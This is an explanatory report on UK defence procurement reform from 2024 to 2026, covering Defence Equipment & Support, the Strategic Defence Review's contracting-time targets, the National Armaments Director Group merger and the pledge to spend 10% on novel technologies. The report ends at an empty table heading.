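# Defence Equipment & Support and the reform of UK defence procurement, 2024 to 2026

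## What is Defence Equipment & Support, and how have the rules for buying equipment changed since 2024?

Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S) is the organisation inside the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that buys and maintains most of the equipment the British armed forces use. The MOD created it in April 2007 by merging the Defence Procurement Agency, which bought equipment, with the Defence Logistics Organisation, which kept it supplied and repaired. DE&S has its headquarters at Abbey Wood in Bristol and handles everything from fighter jets and patrol boats to food and protective clothing. It also runs munitions depots and the British Forces Post Office.

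DE&S has been an executive agency since April 2014. It remains part of the MOD but has its own advisory board, accounts and budget for running costs. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office allow it to depart from normal civil service practice, mostly in how it recruits, keeps and deploys staff. According to Defence Equipment & Support's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the agency's 11,777 civilian and military staff managed 666 live projects that year, 27 of them major government projects. DE&S spent £13.257 billion, about half on new equipment and half on supporting equipment already in service.

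Hardly any of that was DE&S's own money. Until 2026-27 the MOD delegated most of the equipment budget to the Front Line Commands: the Royal Navy, the British Army, the Royal Air Force and Cyber & Specialist Operations Command. Each command decided what it needed most and agreed a plan with DE&S that listed what DE&S would buy, for how much and by when. DE&S's own budget covered its running costs, which came to £1.328 billion in 2025-26.

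Rupert Pearce took charge of defence procurement as National Armaments Director in October 2025. He told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in June 2026 that DE&S used to receive very detailed requirements, often from a single command, and "go off and get it done" (*SDR implementation*, 2026). By then, the command had already made many of the choices that drive a project's cost and length.

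### The Integrated Procurement Model

Ajax, a tracked armoured reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, is the best-known case of what can go wrong. In 2014 the MOD ordered 589 from General Dynamics for about £5.5 billion, with some 1,200 requirements, and expected the first to enter service in 2017. Noise and vibration harmed soldiers during trials, and the MOD had to stop testing. More than a decade after the order, the interim chief executive of Defence Equipment & Support was still reporting a "precautionary approach" to the vehicle while investigators examined safety concerns.

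The Conservative government named Ajax as a failure when it announced new buying rules in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence's policy paper, *Integrated Procurement Model* (2024), draws lessons about behaviour as much as engineering: the need to report problems honestly, resist optimism bias, and keep analysing risk as a programme develops. It also warns more generally that a military that waits for a "100% exquisite" solution will probably get it too late.

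One of the model's five features was what the MOD called a joined-up approach, which meant weighing spending choices across the whole of defence. A command can rank its own projects, but someone above both services has to choose between an Army vehicle and a Navy radar. The MOD wanted a single defence-wide portfolio in place before the next Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. But in June 2026 Pearce told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the MOD still lacked this strategic view of its programmes, and that his group would hold its first quarterly portfolio review that afternoon.

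As part of its "checks and balances" reforms, the MOD moved expert advice to the start of a programme, when changing course is still cheap. The advice was to cover technology, the industrial base, export prospects and above all integration, meaning whether equipment works with everything else the forces own. The MOD gave the integration work to a new Integration Design Authority in UK Strategic Command (now Cyber & Specialist Operations Command). The authority was due to offer its first services from April 2024 and a full advice and assurance service by the end of 2025.

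The MOD also began to consider exports from the start of a project. Project sponsors had to assess foreign demand at the main decision points, and designers were to make equipment easier to adapt for overseas customers. The MOD expected exports to make British industry more resilient and to strengthen ties with allies. That may well be right, but adding export criteria conflicts somewhat with the aim of buying equipment faster, because bid evaluators have more to assess. The MOD limited this risk by applying the criteria only "where appropriate and proportionate", and chose the purchase of a new medium helicopter as the trial case.

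Under the fourth feature, which the MOD called empowering industrial innovation, officials were to talk to companies before fixing requirements and publish more about future purchases so that firms could plan their research around them. The MOD and the Defence Suppliers Forum, a standing body of officials and companies, also set a joint target of halving the time a purchase takes to reach a signed contract.

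Spiral development was the largest departure from past practice. The MOD fields equipment before it meets every requirement, then upgrades it in stages using new technology and what troops learn from it. James Cartlidge, then Minister for Defence Procurement, spoke of seeking 60 to 80% of what is possible at first. The policy paper gives no percentage and uses only the phrase "minimum deployable capability".

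Spiral development in effect reverses the priorities of the Ajax programme, which kept its requirements fixed while its delivery date moved. Under the new approach, a project team could fix the cost and the date, then challenge companies to offer the best equipment they could within both. The approach is weakest after the first version arrives, because later stages need money that hasn't been spent elsewhere and contracts that allow for changes. Without them, the forces are left with the unfinished version. The Ministry of Defence recognised this and promised to change its financial processes and contracts to allow for upgrades. It also accepted that spiral development would not suit every programme.

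Alongside the five features, the reform included two time limits that the MOD had first set in its 2023 Defence Command Paper. The MOD would deliver equipment programmes within five years and digital programmes within three. Officials expected the most complex major projects to take longer, so the limits did not apply to the programmes with the worst delays.

RAND Europe, a research institute that has advised the MOD on procurement, gave the model a mixed reception in *Pace Through Integration? UK Defence Attempts Procurement Reform, Again* (2024). Lucia Retter and Stuart Dee thought the contents creditable and recognised many approaches that RAND had recommended over the years. But governments had already reworked the system several times, from the Bernard Gray review of 2009 to the relaunch of DE&S in 2014, and they thought staff who had lived through those changes might be hard to enthuse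 about another. A book on British defence procurement had called for the same cultural change in 2008. Retter and Dee also found very little detail on implementation and noted that "spiral development" means different things to different people. The government's spring budget, announced that same month, contained no new money for defence in the short term, they added.

There was little time to test whether they were right about the model. Labour won the general election in July 2024, less than five months after the announcement, and ordered its own review.

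### The Strategic Defence Review and segmented procurement

The UK government published the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), led by former defence secretary and NATO secretary general Lord Robertson, in June 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, the review concluded that the assumptions behind defence planning since the Cold War were no longer sufficient, and that the UK must be ready to deter a high-intensity war and, if necessary, to fight and win one. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

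Recommendation 8 of the Strategic Defence Review was meant to end the practice of putting every purchase through much the same process. A member of the review team explained in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that a system the MOD built to buy aircraft carriers does not work for software or drones, which change too fast. If a drone contract takes three years to agree, the drone may be obsolete before the contract is signed.

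The reviewers therefore sorted purchases into three classes, each with its own target time for reaching a contract. This is called segmented procurement, or the "3-2-1" model (three months, two years, one year). The first column of the table below uses the SDR's names for the classes, and the examples come from Naval Technology, a trade publication.

| Class in the SDR | Target time to contract | Examples |
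|---|---|---|
| Major modular platforms | Two years | Ships, tanks, aircraft |
| Pace-setting spiral and modular upgrades | One year | Communications, sensors, weapons systems |
| Rapid commercial exploitation | Three months | Software, AI, off-the-shelf drones |

The rapid class also carries protected funding, through a pledge to spend at least 10% of the equipment procurement budget on novel technologies.

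The SDR defines its classes more narrowly than officials now describe them. Its one-year class is for upgrades, but Pearce speaks of "our systems" in general. Its three-month class is for commercial technology that the MOD can put to use quickly, but Pearce applies three months to "everything else". A newly designed missile, for example, is not a large platform, an upgrade or a commercial product, so it has no obvious class under the SDR's wording. Under Pearce's description, it has a year to reach contract. The reviewers also did not specify in the recommendation when each period starts. It could be when a command first identifies a need, when the MOD approves a budget, or when it invites bids, so two officials could honestly measure the same purchase and get results that differ by years.

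Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, criticised the SDR's targets more broadly in *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*. They observed that most of the targets concern setting up institutions and processes, and that many of the rest are vague. The contracting times are precise, but the criticism still partly applies to them because a contract is itself a step in a process.

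By December 2025 the government was treating the 2024 Integrated Procurement Model as part of its newer reforms. When a parliamentarian asked for the timetable for key equipment upgrades under the model, the defence minister Luke Pollard gave none. He wrote that the model's intent "has been integrated into" the SDR and the Defence Industrial Strategy, the government's plan for the defence sector (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2025).

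A fair amount of evidence supports Pollard's account. Spiral development survives in the name of the one-year class. The defence-wide portfolio also survives, as do the commercial pathways, which are ready-made procedures for particular kinds of purchase. In 2024 the MOD promised three pathways by the end of that year, for spiral development, innovation and low-complexity purchases. In June 2026 Jim Carter, the MOD's head of commercial affairs, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that six of a planned nine pathways were in use. The innovation pathway was due to go live that month, about eighteen months late if it is the one promised in 2024.

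Neither Pollard's answer nor Recommendation 8 includes the five-year and three-year limits on delivery. Pollard refers to speeding up delivery in general terms, but his only targets are for time to contract. The shift from delivery limits to contract targets is clearest in the UK government's *Defence Industrial Strategy 2025* (2025). Ministers argued there that "whoever gets technology to their frontline forces the fastest, wins", but the targets they offered in support were for getting projects "on contract".

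### Time to contract: targets and results

The reviewers had asked for the new system by March 2026, and segmented procurement took effect on 1 April. By June the MOD had published a guide to each of the three classes. Carter said that 300 live procurements had been declared as using one of the pathways, and that in May more than 70% of procurements were doing so. The main aim, originally to halve the time to contract, was now to cut it by two-thirds.

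Pearce's best results came from small purchases. Those on the low-complexity pathway were taking around 60 days on average to reach contract. Commercial X, a small team that Pearce compared to a skunkworks, signs digital contracts worth up to £50 million. It had placed about 940 contracts in an average of 54 days, and the average had fallen to 44 days in the current year. Two-thirds of the contracts went to small and medium-sized companies.

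These averages are well within the three-month target, and 940 contracts are too many for the result to be luck. It is less clear how much faster buying has become, because Carter did not say how long similar purchases took before. The averages are also a poor guide to how long warships take to buy. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly, who runs the delivery of most large equipment programmes, told the same hearing that big programmes "will take a long time; they always do".

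In October 2026, Pearce and the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, gave figures for the larger classes to another House of Lords committee, the Industry and Regulators Committee, as Forces News reported in *Change needed, but progress being made to procure kit for Armed Forces*. Pearce wanted to cut the time for large platforms from an average of six years to two, for systems from three years to one, and for everything else to three months. Streeting said the time for large platforms had already fallen from six years to "just under five" since the SDR was published.

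If that figure is right, the MOD has got a little over a quarter of the way to its target in sixteen months. That would be good progress, but there are reasons to be careful with the figure. In the Forces News account, neither Streeting nor Pearce said how many contracts it was based on. The MOD signs few contracts for large platforms in any year, so one quick purchase, or the absence of one very slow one, can move the average by months. Pearce said in October that his group had metrics to track progress. Four months earlier, he had told a peer who asked about performance indicators that he did not yet have measurements in place that satisfied him.

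Timing also makes Streeting's figure hard to interpret. If it is an average over contracts that the MOD has signed since the SDR, it may include purchases that began under the old rules. A platform that reached contract in autumn 2026 after five years began in 2021, before both the SDR and the Integrated Procurement Model, so the new rules can have shortened only the last part of the process. Purchases that began under the new rules will distort the average in the other direction for a while, because the quickest reach contract first. If two start in June 2025, and one takes fourteen months to reach contract and the other four years, only the quick one counts in October 2026. The average will therefore look better at first than it will once the slower purchases reach contract. If the figure is instead a forecast for purchases still under way, it reflects what project teams expect, and optimism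 bias was one of the faults the MOD found in Ajax.

DE&S's own results for 2025-26 are less encouraging, though not conclusive. DE&S sorts its projects into five groups, one for each of the four commands and one for strategic programmes, and tracks whether they slip against their forecasts. Among projects with outline but not full approval, roughly the stage before a main contract, two of the five groups slipped during the year. The slippage was minor and mainly caused by delays in awarding contracts. Late contracts were also one of the main reasons DE&S spent less than planned.

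The peers were also dissatisfied. According to Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days?*, their November 2026 report called for faster procurement, less aversion to risk and a "significant shift in the culture" of how the MOD buys new technology. Baroness Hayter, who chairs the committee, welcomed the ministry's recognition that it needed to change but said it must do so faster.

### Why a faster contract may not mean faster delivery

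The SDR's targets cover only the time it takes to sign a contract, which is the first part of the total wait for equipment. The supplier then still has to finish the design, build the equipment, test it and hand it over, and the forces have to train with it.

How much this matters depends on what the MOD is buying. For commercial products, time to contract is a decent proxy for time to delivery, because little is left to do once the contract is signed. Carter's example was Skyhammer, an anti-drone system from Cambridge Aerospace, which the MOD bought and fielded within four weeks in April 2026.

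The MOD awarded the £316 million contract for DragonFire, a laser weapon for shooting down drones, in five months. Carter expects the first to be on a Type 45 destroyer in 2027, five years earlier than originally planned. But a working demonstrator had already shot down high-speed drones in trials before the award. The five months cover only the last administrative step of a much longer development, so a team starting from an untested idea is unlikely to be as fast.

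Most of the risk in buying large platforms comes after the contract is signed. The Ajax contract was signed in 2014, and the problems that made the programme notorious all came later. DE&S's current projects show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Among projects with full approval, the stage at which suppliers build and deliver, forecast schedules lengthened in all five groups in 2025-26. DE&S put this down mainly to affordability, supply chain delays and technical problems, none of which would obviously have been prevented by signing earlier. DE&S did meet 23 of its 28 highest-priority milestones on time, 19 of them early. But it had agreed these milestones with the commands as that year's priorities, and the wider set of projects could still have slipped.

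A target for signing contracts can also move delay to after the signing. A team under pressure to sign within two years can settle the design properly and early, which Pearce hopes will result from closer work with industry. It can also leave difficult questions for later, which shortens the time to contract but not the time to delivery.

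## What happened to DE&S inside the National Armaments Director Group?

Since April 2025, DE&S has been part of a much larger buying organisation, the National Armaments Director (NAD) Group. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, announced the director's post on 25 October 2024, as Shephard Media reported in *UK makes big moves to fix "broken" defence procurement system*. He wanted the new director to cut waste and strengthen British suppliers.

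### Four areas and a new director

On 1 April 2025 the MOD reorganised itself into four areas, which officials call the Quad. The House of Commons Defence Committee set out their duties in the notice for its *Introductory session with the National Armaments Director*:

- The Department of State sets policy and strategic direction. Its head is the Permanent Secretary, Jeremy Pocklington, the MOD's most senior civil servant.
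- The Military Strategic Headquarters, under the Chief of the Defence Staff, designs the armed forces and runs operations. The heads of the Front Line Commands sit within it.
- The Defence Nuclear Enterprise handles all nuclear work, including submarines and warheads.
- The NAD Group combines DE&S with the MOD's estates, science, digital, commercial and export organisations.

Rupert Pearce, the National Armaments Director, put the group's staff at 28,000 in December 2025, so DE&S supplied about two-fifths of them. As well as buying, he is responsible for the Defence Industrial Strategy, supply chain resilience, defence exports and procurement reform, according to the Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director to drive forward defence reform and bolster national arsenal*.

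Andy Start, the chief executive of DE&S, became the group's interim director in March 2025 and set it up. Pearce, who had run the satellite company Inmarsat, took over on 14 October on a five-year appointment, and Start became his deputy. Sources disagree about when Start stopped running DE&S. DE&S's list of leadership changes gives April 2025, but Lieutenant General Sir Simon Hamilton, the interim chief executive, wrote that he took over from Start in October. *Andy Start departs MoD after completing procurement restructure* (Markson, 2026) also gives October. Start may have kept the title for six months while Hamilton, his deputy, did most of the work of running DE&S.

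Full integration followed on 1 April 2026. Start retired that month, and the MOD abolished his post as deputy, which it had created only for the transition, according to the ministry's *NAD Group fully established as Deputy NAD Andy Start retires*.

### What remains of DE&S

DE&S still exists, but mainly as a set of employment terms and legal permissions. According to Defence Equipment & Support, the MOD has kept it as an executive agency for 2026-27 "for the purposes of delivery", while its work runs under the group's new business areas. Former DE&S staff keep their terms and conditions. The agency also keeps its special freedoms and delegated powers, but only within its old boundary. Its longer-term status is under review.

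DE&S's freedoms as an agency are valuable enough to explain why the MOD did not simply close it. DE&S can approve contracts up to £150 million, a higher limit than other departments have. It is exempt from some Cabinet Office controls, including those on redundancy and training, and it may pay up to 23 civilians at or above the Treasury's threshold for senior pay. If the MOD ends the agency's status, it will have to extend these freedoms to the whole group, find another basis for them or give them up. Until then, people doing similar jobs in the group can work under different rules.

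DE&S has lost its separate leadership. An advisory board for the whole group replaced the DE&S board, whose chair, Mark Russell, stepped down. Five of the old board's non-executive directors moved to the group. Hamilton left to become Deputy Chief of the General Staff.

The MOD also renamed the areas in which DE&S staff work. DE&S had four of them in 2025-26.

| DE&S area in 2025-26 | What it did | Name since 1 April 2026 |
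|---|---|---|
| Options and Commissioning | Took requests from the forces and set up projects | National Armaments Plans and Portfolios |
| Core Delivery | Bought equipment and supported it in service | National Armaments Materiel |
| Corporate and Shared Services | Planning, governance and business services | National Armaments Corporate |
| System Integration | Made equipment and systems work together | No successor named |

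System Integration appears in neither DE&S's list of new names nor the Ministry of Defence's description of the group in *National Armaments Director Group*. Its staff may have joined one of the other areas. Losing the function would be strange, since the 2024 reforms were meant to bring in advice early, above all on integration.

The rest of the group came from elsewhere in the MOD. For example, Defence Digital became National Armaments Digital and Data, and Defence Support became National Armaments Logistics and Support. The group also has separate areas for exports, commercial policy, infrastructure and innovation.

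### One purchase under the old system and the new

Suppose small drones threaten the Army's supply convoys and the Army wants a way to stop them.

Under the old system, the Army would have written the requirement, perhaps for a truck-mounted gun with a stated range and rate of fire. It would have ranked the gun against its other needs and paid for it from the budget that the MOD delegated to it. DE&S would have agreed a cost and a date with the Army, run the competition and signed the contract. If the gun arrived late, DE&S would have answered to the MOD for delivery. But the Army would have chosen the specification and controlled the funding, so each could have blamed the other with some justification.

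Pearce told the Defence Committee on 16 December 2025 that, under the new system, the military side hands over the problem and the NAD Group works out the solution. Plans and Portfolios would compare a gun with, say, a jammer or a cheap interceptor from a small British company. It would consider speed, cost, export prospects and British control of the technology as well as performance. Army officers would still advise, but the NAD Group would choose the solution and pay for it from its own budget. A team in National Armaments Materiel would then run the purchase.

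The authority to sign contracts has changed least. Under DE&S's rules, a commercial officer needs a professional licence and a personal delegation to commit the MOD to a contract, and those delegations still apply to DE&S's former staff.

Accountability for the result is less clear. Pearce is responsible for whether the equipment arrives and works, but Pocklington, as the MOD's principal accounting officer, answers to Parliament for the money. At the December hearing, the MP Derek Twigg asked how far the investment budget was overspent. Pearce said "modestly" but refused to give a figure, saying that was for the accounting officer to do.

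Many current projects will not follow the new route from the beginning because the commands wrote their requirements years ago. Pearce told the committee that the new structure "does not magically solve" the problems of troubled programmes already under way.

### From eight budgets to one

The transfer of budgets probably matters more than the new names. Pearce oversees a single investment budget that the MOD formed from eight procurement budgets. The MOD now divides its spending into three functions, Invest, Readiness and Operate, and the NAD Group is responsible for Invest. The Defence Committee's chair, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, put the investment budget at £11 billion a year. DE&S's budget for 2025-26 was larger, at £15.870 billion, but it covered support for existing equipment as well as new purchases.

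In December 2025 Pearce was already describing the investment budget as the group's. But DE&S dates the transfer of the commands' equipment and support budget to 2026-27, a year after DE&S joined the group.

Pooling the money should make it easier to move. If a ship falls a year behind schedule and £200 million goes unspent, a Navy with its own budget has good reason to spend the money on something else naval, even if the Army's convoys need protection more urgently. A director with a single budget can pay to protect the convoys instead. Pearce also wants to end the habit of adding new projects without stopping old ones, which pushes unaffordable work into the next year.

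To do this well, Pearce needs to compare projects across the services, and the system for doing so is still new. The group is arranging its projects into portfolios so that managers can plan related ones together and, for instance, have an aircraft and its missiles arrive at the same time. The first portfolio, for "lethality", began on 31 March 2026, and the others were to follow during 2026-27, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Defence* (2026), a summary of Pocklington's report to the Public Accounts Committee. Without working portfolios, Pearce could move money within a single budget but would have little basis for deciding where it should go.

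### DE&S's results in the merger year

DE&S's results for 2025-26 were mixed. The earlier figures in the table below come from its *Annual Report & Accounts 2024-25*, except for the engagement score, which is calculated from the two-point fall DE&S reported a year later.

| Measure | 2024-25 | 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic milestones met on time or early | 90% | 82% |
| Spending on equipment and support | £12.171 billion | £13.257 billion |
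| Completed assets delivered | £3.83 billion | £5.483 billion |
| Inventory delivered | £2.33 billion | £2.056 billion |
| Staff engagement score | 57% | 55% |

The fall in the milestone score is less serious than it looks, because there were so few milestones that two more successes would have raised the score to 89%. DE&S blamed the misses mainly on technical problems.

DE&S spent £2.613 billion less than its 2025-26 budget, a shortfall of about 16%. In 2024-25 the shortfall was £444 million, or 3.5%, according to DE&S. Spending still rose by 9% between the two years, so the larger underspend was not simply a result of DE&S buying less. Because the government's spending review had disrupted the 2025-26 budget, DE&S judged its financial control against a forecast instead. It spent 5.2% less than that forecast, which covers a narrower set of spending. Hamilton attributed the underspend to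 supply chain disruption, rescheduled projects, suppliers' difficulties in delivering and fierce competition for factory capacity.

The staff survey results were the only ones that DE&S blamed on reorganisation. Engagement missed its target of 62%, and scores fell on eight of nine themes, including leadership and the management of change. Russell thought the results reflected "understandable uncertainty" about the changes. That is plausible, but besides the merger, DE&S was completing an internal reorganisation that it had designed in 2024, with new management arrangements for its staff. It also had too few people for its workload, with planned work exceeding staff capacity by 14.3% against a target of zero.

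None of these figures can isolate the effect of the merger. Full integration came the day after the financial year ended, so the results can at most show the effects of preparing for it. The war in Ukraine and rearmament across Europe were also putting pressure on the same factories. The good results are just as hard to attribute to the merger, because the year's largest deliveries included development work on weapons for the Protector drone and upgrades to the F-35 fighter, both long programmes to which a reorganisation in April 2025 contributed little. The MOD also moved all of DE&S at once, so no comparable group of projects remained under the old arrangements.

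Comparisons with later years will also have problems. For example, the Cabinet Office is replacing the staff survey, so even the engagement score may not continue in the same form.

### The case for one buyer, and the objections

The argument for the NAD Group is that separate organisations leave gaps in procurement. A command may write a requirement while knowing little about what industry can build, and the buyer who receives it may have no power to change it. Pearce told the Defence Committee that the old arrangement could produce a platform with no munitions ready for it. The MOD argues, in text reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Armaments Director*, that the group brings simpler reporting lines, better coordination and less duplication.

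Calvin Bailey, a member of the Defence Committee, gave figures that offer this argument some support. He said DE&S delivered about 60% of its large contracts on time, against about 49% for comparable projects worldwide. If he is right, DE&S was not the weakest part of the system, and it made sense to change who sets requirements and holds the money. The figures are also a reason not to expect too much from reorganising DE&S itself.

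Andrew Curtis, a former RAF officer who has written a book on defence management, thinks that moving the money was a mistake. At the hearing for the Defence Committee's *Defence Reform* (2025), he argued that the services would become "pressure groups". In 2011 Lord Levene's review had recommended making them responsible for their own equipment budgets so that they would bear the cost of their choices. In the convoy example, the Army would have a reason to accept a cheaper gun if it were paying, but otherwise it can demand the best and leave Pearce to find the money.

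Pearce replies that he can refuse. His group has both the investment budget and the staff who start programmes, so it can insist that something else stops before a new project begins. Lieutenant General Reilly said she now had a single prioritised list for the first time. This is a reasonable answer, provided ministers support Pearce when a service chief objects. Holding the budget did not reliably restrain the services' demands either. The MOD ordered Ajax, with its long list of requirements, three years after Levene reported, although many of those requirements may have predated his report.

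Two officials of equal rank, the Permanent Secretary and the Chief of the Defence Staff, used to lead the MOD. Now there are four leaders, an arrangement Twigg criticised as "decision by committee". Curtis pointed out that Michael Heseltine inherited a similar group of four as Defence Secretary in the 1980s and cut it to two because it did not work. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute expected the MOD to reply that the Permanent Secretary is still first among equals. He doubted that this would answer much of the criticism, since the National Armaments Director now helps to design the force that the Chief of the Defence Staff directs.

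When the MP Jesse Norman asked how the Quad was meant to work, Pearce said that he was "the recipient of the structure" and had not designed it. He thought it gave him control of most of what he needed, and he described his dealings with the armed forces as continuous. That may be enough to settle ordinary disagreements, but his answer does not explain who decides when the four members cannot agree, unless every such dispute goes to the Defence Secretary.

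Norman also asked why nuclear programmes were outside Pearce's control. The MOD has one main buyer for conventional equipment and a separate organisation for nuclear programmes, and Pearce thought it sensible for the nuclear managers to concentrate entirely on renewing the deterrent. Nuclear work takes between 18 and 25% of the defence budget, according to Beyond the Vote's *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026), which summarises a Public Accounts Committee report. The report also criticised Parliament's limited oversight of this spending.

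Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, was more worried about honesty. He had secured a Commons debate on the new post in June 2025, as Parallel Parliament's *National Armaments Director Debate* (2025) records. In December he told Pearce that the committee's hearings on Ajax had revealed a culture of over-optimism, particularly in DE&S, and that the officials in charge had not known who they reported to. Pearce did not dispute this and promised to reward people who admit problems early.

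A single chain of command should at least make it clear where to report. It also removes a check, because the organisation that chooses a solution now pays for it, buys it and reports on its progress. Under the old system, the Army had a strong reason to complain when DE&S was late, because its own money was at stake. The Military Strategic Headquarters can still complain, but it has less power to withhold payment.

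Curtis's most basic complaint was that the MOD had published no study showing why the new structure would solve its problems. Since then, the MOD has mostly offered examples. It credits the NAD Group with a new office for small businesses and with Taskforce Sabre, which helps British industry to support partners in the Gulf. Both may be useful, but the MOD could have created either without merging anything. Pocklington also reported faster contracting in a July 2026 letter to the Public Accounts Committee, but much of the evidence came from Commercial X, which had been placing contracts since 2023.

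Curtis also warned that the services can outlast any minister who tries to reform them, since Defence Secretaries stay for two and a half years on average. Healey stayed for less than that. Dan Jarvis had the job by June 2026, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Former Para appointed new UK Defence Secretary*, and Wes Streeting had it by October. Pearce's appointment runs until October 2030, which gives the reform some continuity. But he has no authority over the Chief of the Defence Staff, so when he and the Chief disagree, he will need the backing of whoever is Defence Secretary.

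## What does the pledge to spend 10% on novel technologies commit the ministry to?

The pledge commits the MOD to spending at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies every year from 2026-27. The MOD decides what counts as novel and has not published a definition. It plans to exceed the target in each of the four years to 2029-30. But it has not published figures for its spending on such technologies before the pledge, and its first progress report is not due until July 2027.

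### How the wording changed

Rachel Reeves announced the pledge as Chancellor in the Spring Statement of 26 March 2025. Nine days later, Maria Eagle said in the written answer *Technology* (2025) that the ministry would spend "at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget" on novel technologies, starting the next year. The Strategic Defence Review that June also expressed the 10% as a share of the equipment procurement budget.

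The word "procurement" normally means buying new equipment, as opposed to supporting what is already in service. Support accounts for about half of DE&S's spending, so if the split is similar across the MOD, leaving the word out would roughly double the sum the pledge requires.

Army Technology's report on Reeves's speech, *UK MoD told to spend 10% of equipment budget on innovative tech*, had already shortened the base for the 10% to the "equipment budget". In September 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told the Commons that he wanted more of "our defence budget" to go on new technology, "with 10% going to those advanced technologies", according to Westminster Brief's transcript, *Defence Investment Plan*. Taken literally, 10% of the whole defence budget would be almost £7 billion a year. By December, in *Defence Equipment* (2025), he was promising "10% of our equipment budget", without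 "at least".

He restored both "at least" and "procurement" to the pledge in February 2026, and in May he called it an "ambition". The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (DIP, 2026), published on 30 June, sets out spending for the four years to 2029-30. It sets the target at 10% of the "annual Equipment Programme budget", but the table meant to prove compliance measures spending against "Equipment Procurement".

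The wording moved back and forth too often for this to look like a deliberate change of policy. Ministers were probably speaking loosely. The inconsistency still leaves outsiders unsure which budget to check the pledge against.

### What counts as novel

In 2025, Eagle gave uncrewed systems, autonomous systems and AI as examples and said that work on a formal definition was under way. Over a year later, on 21 May 2026, Pollard wrote that the MOD would finalise the definition as part of the DIP, according to Parallel Parliament. Neither the procurement chapter nor the innovation chapter of the published plan defines novel technologies. The plan lists "areas such as AI, autonomy, quantum and directed energy weapons" (lasers and similar devices) and then gives planned spending by category.

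| Year | AI and autonomy | Uncrewed systems | Novel weapons | Cyber | Space | Other | Total | Share of equipment procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | £380m | £330m | £280m | £150m | £30m | £910m | £2.1bn | 12% |
| 2027-28 | £700m | £340m | £330m | £220m | £80m | £890m | £2.6bn | 12% |
| 2028-29 | £1.2bn | £220m | £350m | £230m | £110m | £980m | £3.1bn | 15% |
| 2029-30 | £1.3bn | £160m | £350m | £190m | £200m | £1.1bn | £3.2bn | 16% |

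"Other" is the largest category over the four years, at about £3.9 billion, and the MOD does not explain what it contains. Some of it may be quantum technology, which has no column of its own. Without "Other", novel spending would be about 7% of equipment procurement in 2026-27 and 8% in 2027-28, and would reach 10% only in 2028-29. The MOD therefore needs "Other" to meet its pledge in the first two years, and nobody outside government can examine those purchases.

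The boundary between the first two categories is also unclear. A drone that navigates for itself could belong in either, so the fall in spending on "uncrewed systems" doesn't necessarily mean the MOD will buy fewer drones.

When an MP asked whether the 10% would include programmes that existed before the Spring Statement, Pollard replied in *Defence Equipment* (2026) that it would include "a significant number" of them. This is partly reasonable, since a laser weapon can still be novel if work on it began in 2023. But it means the MOD could meet part of the target by relabelling what it was already buying.

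In April 2025 another MP asked what share of the procurement budget had gone on novel technology in each of the previous five years. Eagle replied in *Defence Equipment* (2025) that the MOD was investing "significant funding", but gave no percentage. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much of the 12% is relabelled existing spending. Reaching 12% would triple the share if it had been 4%, but change it very little if it was already 11%.

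### A tenth of which budget?

The MOD doesn't publish the size of the budget behind its percentages, but it can be estimated roughly. If £2.1 billion is 12% of equipment procurement in 2026-27, that budget is about £17 billion. The same calculation gives £20 billion to £21 billion for each of the later years. The table below compares the 2026-27 estimate with other budgets that readers might mistake for it. The figure for all equipment spending comes from Pollard's January answer in *Defence Equipment* (2026).

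| Possible base | Size | One tenth |
|---|---|---|
| DE&S spending on procurement, 2025-26 | About £6.6bn | £660m |
| The NAD Group's investment budget | £11bn | £1.1bn |
| Equipment procurement implied by the DIP, 2026-27 | About £17bn | £1.7bn |
| All MOD spending on equipment, 2024-25 | £24.9bn | £2.5bn |
| MOD capital budget, 2026-27 | £26.6bn | £2.7bn |

The planned £2.1 billion is more than a tenth of the first three budgets and less than a tenth of the last two. It would be only about 8% of all equipment spending.

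The bases differ because they cover different spending. DE&S is one buyer among several, and its figure excludes most nuclear work. The NAD Group's budget also excludes nuclear programmes, which may explain much of the gap between £11 billion and £17 billion. The figure for all equipment spending probably includes support. The capital budget also pays for buildings and other long-lived assets that are not military equipment.

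Neither the budget of UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) nor planned spending on autonomous systems shows whether the MOD is meeting the pledge. UKDI, the MOD's body for new technology, has a protected £400 million a year. That is about a fifth of planned novel spending in 2026-27, and the rest can go through other parts of the MOD. The plan also includes over £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years (about £1.25 billion a year), which is 4% of the £125 billion capital budget for the period. That share isn't comparable with the 10% pledge, because autonomy is only one kind of novel technology and the pledge isn't measured against the capital budget.

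In the table of novel spending, the columns for AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems add up to about £4.6 billion, so some of the £5 billion must be in other columns or outside the novel total.

Even with an agreed base, a percentage can mislead. If £2 billion of conventional purchases slipped into the following year while novel spending stayed at £2.1 billion, the novel share would rise from 12% to nearly 14% without the forces receiving any extra drones. Slippage on this scale is realistic because DE&S alone underspent its 2025-26 budget by £2.6 billion.

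### The two £5 billion announcements

The government has twice announced £5 billion for this kind of technology. It made the first announcement with the SDR in June 2025, in the press release *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. That money was to be spent "this Parliament", with more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for directed energy weapons. The second announcement came a year later, in *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, and covered only drones and autonomy, over the four years to 2029-30. Directed energy weapons have a separate £490 million in the DIP.

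The two packages cover different periods, so their figures are not directly comparable. The money for autonomy appears to rise by about £1 billion and the money for directed energy to fall by half, but the MOD may have spent some of the first package in 2025-26, before the second period began. The periods also overlap, so adding the two sums to make £10 billion would count much of the same money twice.

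The June 2026 press release lists programmes by service but gives few prices. The DIP gives prices for most of the programmes, and the breakdown below combines the two.

| Service | Main programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|
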